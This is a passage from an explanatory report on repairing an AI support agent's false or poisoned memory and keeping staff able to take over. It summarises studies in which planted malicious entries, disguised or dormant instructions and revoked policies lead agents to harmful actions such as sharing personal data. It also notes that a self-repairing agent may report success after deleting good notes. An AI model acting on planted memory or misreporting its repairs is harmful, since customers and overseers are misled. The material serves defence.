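| Delete by provenance | The 40 notes from the faulty version | 39 correct notes | The restored version's note about the discount, and the summary |
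| Delete along dependencies, then replay affected work | Both false notes and the false line in the summary | Little, if the recorded links are right, but replay takes time | Copies with no recorded link to the false note |

Wiping the memory makes sense when it holds little of value, or when staff can't trust any of it. Wiping is a poor choice for an agent that has spent months learning which products customers confuse.

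A snapshot is a copy of the memory saved at one moment. It is simple to restore, and staff only need to know when the trouble started, not which notes are false. It should include the summaries and search index from the same moment, since old notes with a new index could still return the false policy. Restoring it can also bring back information the retailer was right to delete, such as the details of a customer who has since asked to have them removed.

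Staff can avoid most of the losses by loading the snapshot beside the current memory and listing the differences. An employee who spends a minute on each of the 60 new notes can review them in an hour and keep the 58 correct ones. That wouldn't be practical with 60,000 notes. Ding and colleagues point out that some memory systems have checkpoints but don't connect them to the decisions that a bad memory influenced. Restoring a checkpoint therefore doesn't show the retailer which customers to contact.

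### Deleting by source

Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data. If each note's provenance includes the agent version that wrote it, staff can delete the faulty version's notes with one command.

Munirathinam tested this approach with PurgeBench, a benchmark he developed. It plants 30 harmful entries in a memory, runs a repair and calculates a recovery score:

RC = [2 × ER × UR ÷ (ER + UR)] × RR

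where

- ER measures how thoroughly the repair eradicates the planted content;
- UR measures how much useful memory remains;
- RR measures how well the repaired memory resists the content's return.

The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low. Doing nothing makes ER zero and wiping the memory makes UR zero, so both score zero. A repair with an ER of 0.8, a UR of 0.6 and an RR of 1 would score 0.69. If RR were 0.5, the score would fall to 0.34.

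Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. It removed four of the five kinds of planted entry, including disguised instructions, dormant ones and harmful procedures. The fifth kind was a false instruction hidden inside an otherwise correct memory from a trusted source, and no automatic method could remove it without destroying the correct part. At the retailer, such a note might read "Parcels from the northern warehouse often arrive late, so customers get 20% off". A person would have to edit it. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets aside suspicious notes like this for review.

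Searching the content for signs of an attack scored only 0.036. The detectors look for typical malicious instructions and leaked secrets, and a plausible false policy resembles neither.

Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the memory format whose source field performed so well, so an independent test would be useful. The result also depends on an entry's source being a good guide to whether the entry is false. The retailer's false note came from its own agent, so a rule that removes entries from untrusted sources would normally keep it. To remove the note with such a rule, staff would have to treat one agent version as untrusted, and they would lose its 39 correct notes.

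### Following dependencies and replaying work

Dependency-based deletion follows the same recorded links that staff use to trace the blast radius. The selective method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* deletes the faulty memories but keeps any dependent item that also has a source unaffected by the fault. It sets aside derived memories that have no such source and still contain the false detail, then redoes only the affected steps that led to the final answer.

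The researchers tested it on 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted four kinds of faulty memory: corrupted records, outdated records that should have been deleted, records about the wrong user and distorted summaries. Every repair method received a list of the faulty memories, so the test didn't measure whether the methods could find them.

In the table, "still correct later" combines the published success rate with the share of successes that failed when the researchers asked the same question again using the repaired memory.

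| Repair | Correct at first | Still correct later | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 32.7% | None | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 19.3% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model direct the repair | 77.3% | 68.0% | All | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies and replay selected steps | 85.3% | 62.7% | All | 5.7 |
| Follow dependencies and replay every step that can be replayed | 84.0% | 78.0% | All | 24.0 |

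The selective method's early lead didn't last, mainly because of outdated records. In cases involving those records, 78.1% of the answers it had corrected went wrong again. Replaying everything gave more lasting results, and the extra replay is probably worthwhile for a policy that the agent will apply to hundreds of customers.

The test provides little evidence about how the method handles derived memories such as the retailer's summary. The method found independent support for 141 of the 143 derived memories it considered, and set none aside. It keeps any item that has at least one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of the item. The retailer's summary draws on many correct notes as well as the false one, so the method would probably keep all of it. Staff should delete the summary and rebuild it from the corrected notes.

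The researchers ran each configuration only once. In a second test of 50 cases, most with several faulty memories, the selective method corrected 68.0% of answers, compared with 54.0% for the next best method.

### Agents that clean their own memory

The retailer could instead ask the agent to repair its own memory. *MemSecBench* tests this with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In each case, an ordinary task exposes the agent to malicious content. If the agent stores it, the researchers make two copies of the memory. They use one to test whether the content causes harm in a later task, and the other to test whether the agent can repair the memory. The repair request has the same neutral wording in every case and doesn't identify the malicious content.

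The agents stored the content in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. When asked to repair their memories, they usually removed the content, but they both removed it and kept every required harmless memory in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Roughly a third of the successful removals also damaged something useful.

The results varied widely, and no memory system was consistently best. With the model GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the agent program OpenClaw achieved a clean repair in 93.3% of cases, while the agent program Hermes did so in 24.0%. A firm therefore can't infer much from testing a memory system alone, and needs to test the combination it uses.

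A language model judged most of the outcomes, and it agreed with each of two human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 500 judgments. The researchers ran each case only once per combination. The retailer's staff would have an easier task because they already know which policy is false. They should still compare the memory before and after the repair, since an agent that reports success may have deleted good notes.

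### Records that stay in use after revocation

Some memory systems keep an old record and mark it as no longer valid. This preserves the history for investigators, but it protects customers only if the agent can't retrieve the old record.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems with nine pairs of policies. In each pair, a revoked policy allowed a harmful action, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and its replacement prohibited it. Nine language models then answered an ordinary request using whatever the memory system returned, with ten trials per model and policy.

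By default, Graphiti returned policies that the researchers had explicitly marked as revoked, and mem0 did so only when they switched off its usual filter. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement every time. The models chose the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Filtering out revoked records before they reached the model reduced this rate to zero. Telling the model to ignore outdated policies reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated.

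The filter works only if the system has recorded the revocation. When Shen and colleagues entered the change as ordinary text, three systems stored both policies and recorded no revocation in any of the nine cases. Graphiti recorded the revocation in four cases and Zep in six, but Zep didn't pass it on to the application. The retailer therefore can't rely on adding the note "We do not offer 20% off for late parcels", because the agent may also find the old note and follow that instead.

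Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares the retrieved records and withholds the older of any two that conflict. It helped in some cases where the system had recorded no revocation, but it also withheld some current facts. An early version inferred the records' ages from the order of the search results. With one memory system that returned no dates, this version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to 100%.

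It is safer for the retailer to move the false note to an archive that investigators can read and the agent can't.

### Errors that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers planted false or outdated records. An agent can also mislead itself by saving its own mistake, then reading and repeating it later. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when this continues for a long time.

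The researchers started with a memory of ten records about an invented fact, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, a language model received eight records chosen at random and answered a question about the fact, and the software added the answer to the memory without deleting anything. The researchers had planted the first errors, but the model produced all the later ones without an attacker.

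Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly correct ones and eight in between. Small differences at the start could decide the outcome. In two runs with the same model, seven of the first eight records it received were false. The memory ended up 6.9% false in the run where the model still answered correctly, and 99.4% false in the run where it repeated the error.

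Correct answers helped more when they came early. Chen and colleagues guaranteed that 15 of the 150 answers were correct and varied when those 15 came. The memory ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when they came first, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% with no guaranteed correct answers. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule.

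One common safeguard, accepting a new answer only if it agreed with most existing ones, left the memory 99.3% false with every model because it rejected corrections. Another, labelling each record with its source, helped only when the source indicated whether the record was true. Deleting records by source therefore suits planted errors better than accidental ones, because an agent that makes accidental errors also writes correct records.

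The percentages don't predict what would happen at a real firm, because the memory never deleted anything and the researchers chose records at random instead of searching for relevant ones. Switching to an ordinary relevance search changed the share of mostly false outcomes by 50 percentage points in one test. Still, the experiment gives the retailer a reason to check new notes against an outside source, such as the official returns policy, rather than against the rest of the memory.

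### Articles and tickets the agent wrote

Suppose the retailer's faulty version also published a help article about the discount and mentioned it in six support tickets. These documents aren't part of the agent's memory, so all four repairs might miss them. The documents can also mislead employees, who may keep promising the discount after the agent has stopped.

Rolling back the agent may not remove the article from its sources either. If the old version retrieves from the live help centre, the agent will read today's articles even with last week's prompt and model.

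Staff should correct these documents before they clean the memory, or the agent may learn the policy again. They can withdraw the article and tell the employees and customers who read it. They should add a visible correction to the tickets but leave the original text, because it may explain why a customer received a promise. They should then refresh the search index and check whether anyone has copied the article into a training guide or a standard reply.

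Removing agent-written articles is easier if the company system records the agent and its version as the author. If the agent publishes under an employee's name, staff can't list the agent's articles, and readers may assume that the employee checked them.

The retailer could also require approval before the agent's text goes into use. In Munirathinam's format, a new memory can stay hidden from searches until a reviewer accepts it. The faulty version wrote 40 notes in 36 hours, or about 27 a day, and an employee could check a day's notes in half an hour. A busier firm might review only articles, learned procedures and notes that mention money.

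### Testing that the memory is gone

One successful attempt can show that a false memory causes harm, but a repair has to close every route through which the memory could return. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* found little research that checks repairs after an agent has started learning again. The retailer should therefore test the agent in three ways, using a copy of its memory and with its payment and email tools disconnected.

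| Test | What the tester does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Asks whether customers with late parcels get a discount | The note, or another copy of the policy |
| Derived task | Says that a parcel is four days late and asks for help | A learned procedure that includes the discount |
| Later session | Repeats both tests in a new session the next day, after the nightly program has run | A policy that has returned from a summary, an index or a company document |

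Staff should run the first two tests before the repair as well. If the agent doesn't mention the discount then, the questions don't detect the fault. Staff should also ask about several correct policies to check that the repair hasn't removed them.

A single correct answer is weak evidence that faulty records are gone, because the agent may retrieve different records each time. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, when 90% of the records were false, four models answered correctly on only 13–23% of single attempts. Given eight attempts, they answered correctly at least once for 63–75% of the questions. An agent could likewise pass one test and still repeat a false policy in the next.

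The retailer's restored version made the false promise in 12 of the 30 conversations (40%) in which it read the note. If the note were still there and the agent read it in every test, the chance of ten clean answers would be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). If the agent had only a 10% chance of reading the note in each test, the probability of ten clean answers would be about 66% (0.96¹⁰). Staff should therefore check which records the agent retrieved as well as what it said.

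Test conversations can create memories. If a tester mentions a 20% discount, the agent may save it as a fact, so staff should turn off memory writing for the first two tests. For the later session, they should turn it back on and let the agent work through ordinary simulated conversations overnight. If the false promise reappears the next day, the sources recorded for the new note may show which copy staff missed.

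## Keeping people able to take over the work

While the invented retailer's staff trace errors and clean the agent's memory, about 1,000 customers a day still write in with requests the agent used to handle. How well the retailer serves them depends on its fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, access and tools available to do the agent's work while the agent is off.

### What can replace a stopped agent

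| Replacement | At the invented retailer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | The old agent takes all conversations | It shares the faulty model, tool or memory |
| Simpler software | A parcel-tracking page and a returns form with fixed rules | It can't handle unusual requests |
| Human staff | Employees answer by phone, chat and email | Too few people, or people without practice or access |
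| Reduced service | Urgent cases today, the rest within three days | Postponed work piles up |

The earlier version is the cheapest replacement because it needs no extra staff, but it may have the same fault. For example, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, a firm whose current and previous versions both ran on that model would have had no working version to restore. A broken refund tool would affect both versions, as the retailer's false policy note did. A firm should list what its versions share and prepare at least one replacement that uses none of it.

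A tracking page that reads the courier's data doesn't need a language model, so it keeps working when the model fails. Some firms have neglected such tools. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, admitted the company was "not necessarily the best company in the world" at phone menus and FAQs, according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. If the AI agent fails at a firm like this, there are few simpler tools to handle requests before they reach staff.

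If the retailer reduces its service, it should prioritize customers whose parcels ship today and anyone reporting a safety problem. It should also extend its returns deadline so nobody loses the right to a refund by waiting for an answer.

### How many people the work needs

Suppose each conversation takes an employee 12 minutes, and an eight-hour shift leaves 6.5 productive hours after breaks and meetings. The agent's 1,000 daily conversations then need

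1,000 × 12 ÷ 60 = 200 hours, and 200 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 31 people

These are people at work on a given day. If the retailer is open seven days a week and each employee works five, it needs 44 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A tracking page that handled 400 of the conversations would cut the number needed at work each day to 19.

The agent's share of the work also matters. Suppose the retailer has 4,000 conversations a day, of which the agent handles 1,000 and 93 staff handle the rest. The staff could cover for the agent by each working a little over two extra hours a day, at least for a day or two. If the agent handled all 4,000, replacing it would take 800 hours of work, or 124 people, and there would be no existing team to work overtime.

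The retailer needs the employees who know the returns policy best both to take over the agent's work and to repair its mistakes. Reading the faulty version's 1,500 conversations at three minutes each takes 75 hours.

### Why a backlog grows

One employee handles 32.5 conversations a day at 12 minutes each. If the retailer finds only 20 people, they answer 650 a day and leave 350 customers waiting. After three days, 1,050 are waiting. If a fifth of those waiting write again each day because nobody has replied, and staff treat each message as a new conversation, the backlog after three days is about 1,270.

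Bringing in the missing 11 people would stop the backlog from growing but hardly reduce it. Thirty-one people can answer about 1,007 conversations a day, only slightly more than the number that arrive, so they would need about 140 days to clear the 1,050 old ones. Clearing them in five days would take 38 people.

A manager who expects such a queue has a reason to leave a suspect agent running. If the queue raised the cost of a needless stop from $300 to $3,000, the retailer should stop its agent only when the probability of a fault reached 77%, up from 25%. The manager would be right to wait below that threshold, so telling managers to act faster won't help much unless the firm also makes stopping cheaper.

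### What staff need besides numbers

Having 31 people available isn't enough. They also need four other things:

- **Practice.** They have handled similar requests recently.
- **Knowledge of exceptions.** They know, for example, which supplier takes back opened kettles. This may exist only in the agent's prompt, or in the memory that staff are about to wipe.
- **System access.** Their accounts work and allow refunds of the necessary size. A firm may have cancelled software licences that nobody seemed to be using.
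- **Manual tools.** The refund screen works while the agent is off. If it sends requests through the agent's gateway, the kill switch may block employees too.

The scarcest of these limits how much work people can take over. If only ten of the 31 have refund accounts, the other 21 can do little for a customer who is owed money. Lack of practice also raises the number of people needed. If conversations take 18 minutes instead of 12, the same work needs 300 hours, or 47 people.

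### Does automation erode skill?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument that automation can erode the skills people need to take over from it. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to watch it and step in when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people usually have to step in when something abnormal is happening, which calls for more skill than routine work does. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in training.

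The best-known recent measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Once the software was in place, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had its help. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

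The software may not have caused all of this, or any of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may simply have been busier (Science Media Centre España, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in this study.

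A later trial in Norway found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used similar software, while they used it and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
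|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same. The trial could have missed a small effect, partly because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using it. Even a temporary loss would matter to the hypothetical retailer, because its employees would have to take over within minutes.

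We can't use the size of the Polish effect to estimate skill loss in office work. The software helped doctors who still performed every examination, whereas an AI customer-service agent takes over whole conversations, so employees may get no practice and could lose more skill. But an employee who is unsure about a refund can look up the policy or ask a colleague. The more likely problem in customer service is that policies and screens have changed since the employee last used them.

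### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna had claimed that its chatbot did the work of 700 people. In May 2025, Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He said customers should always be able to reach a human if they wanted to.

The change was smaller than many accounts suggest. Klarna's pilot had two freelance agents, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". According to CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, Klarna already offered human agents through outside providers, so it was partly moving from outsourcing to hiring directly. Klarna also kept the chatbot, so the case is better evidence about service quality than about what to do when an agent fails.

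Fortune (2026) reports that Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski expects the company's workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If every employee were equally likely to leave, a firm with that turnover would keep only 51% of its original staff after three years and 33% after five. Even without layoffs, it could therefore lose most of the people who used to do the agent's work.

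### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot in June 2025 to find out what callers wanted and pass them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July, the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. ITPro reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

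In August, the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were in fact increasing, the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, and management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months. The union was in a legal dispute with the bank, but the bank's apology supports the union's main point.

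Even the bank's original figure looks too small to justify the cuts. If calls took 12 minutes, as at the invented retailer, 2,000 calls a week would occupy about 12 full-time people, not 45. The bank may have counted other savings, such as shorter calls, but the Finance Sector Union says the bank never provided evidence even for the 2,000.

The cuts also threatened knowledge the bank would have needed if the technology had failed. Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* that one of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked there for 25 years and spent the last few teaching a chatbot how to respond to customers. Sullivan told the annual meeting that some of the jobs the bank offered back weren't the ones people had lost. Reversing job cuts may therefore not restore the same capacity to do the work.

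In February 2026, the bank announced 300 more job cuts and a $90 million programme to prepare employees for changes at work, according to *Commonwealth Bank prepares for the AI revolution* (Ferguson, 2026). In *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, the bank's chief executive, Comyn (2026), wrote that capability, resilience and customer outcomes should guide workforce decisions, "not cost alone".

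### California's 15-minute rule

California's AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), will also give some firms a legal reason to keep people available. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States and protects customers whose account address is in California.

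The law's text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, requires such a business to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during its regular business hours. The business must then make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes;
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day.

Once a person has answered, the business must try to keep any later wait to 15 minutes and the total waiting time to an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

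The duty is less strict than the number alone would make it, because commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance count as a good faith effort. The law also excuses failures due to unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's control, or to emergencies such as IT outages. It doesn't specify whether this excuse covers a business that switches off its own faulty agent. A firm that had no plan for a foreseeable shutdown would have a weak claim to the excuse.

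If the invented retailer were large enough for the law to apply, it could offer appointments when its agent stopped. But 1,000 appointments the next day would still take 200 hours of work, in addition to that day's 1,000 new conversations.

### What each remedy costs

The table assumes the retailer pays $30 per hour of an employee's shift and $45 per productive hour of a contractor's time.

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
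|---|---|---|
| 31 reserve staff on duty every day | $2.7 million | They lose practice if they have nothing to do |
| Contractors on call | $24,000 to reserve them, plus $9,000 for each day of use | They don't know the retailer's exceptions |
| Manual shifts covering 5% of the agent's conversations | $135,000 | They keep skills up but add few people |
| Four half-day drills for 31 people | $15,000 | Skills and access may lapse between drills |

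Full reserves are hard to justify. If the agent is off for five days a year, the reserve staff would pay for themselves only if each of those days would cost the retailer more than $540,000 without them. Most customers asking about a kettle can wait a day or two. The retailer would probably prevent more harm by spending the money on finding faults sooner.

Opponents of AB 1609 made a similar case against earlier drafts. The Reason Foundation argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* that firms use chatbots largely to absorb swings in demand, and that a five-minute limit would force them to employ more people. CalChamber (2026), writing for business groups, warned of "massive costs". Businesses have an interest in stressing the cost, but the retailer's figures suggest that full reserves are indeed expensive.

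The argument is weaker where waiting is dangerous. If 200 of the retailer's 1,000 conversations are urgent, such as those about missing medicine, seven people can answer them. The retailer should make sure it can always call on seven people for these conversations, and handle the other 800 with contractors, overtime and slower service.

If a widely used model fails, many firms will call the same contractors at once, so the contract should guarantee a number of people and a start time. The retailer also has to set up the contractors' accounts and train them beforehand, since neither is quick to do in an emergency.

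In manual shifts, employees would handle 50 randomly chosen conversations a day. If 31 people took turns, each would work a full day of them about every three weeks. Bainbridge likewise suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that wasn't possible. Manual shifts may not fully preserve skills, since the doctors in the Polish study regularly worked without the software and still found fewer growths. But employees would also see when a policy or screen had changed, and the retailer could compare its staff's current performance with the agent's.

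A drill tests whether everything works together, not just how fast the kill switch works. For half a day, 31 people handle all of the agent's roughly 500 conversations using only the manual tools. The retailer records how long each conversation takes, how many refunds are wrong, who can't log in and how many customers are still waiting at the end. The first drill should cover a much smaller share of the conversations. The agent still works properly during a drill, so it can take over any conversations the employees can't finish.
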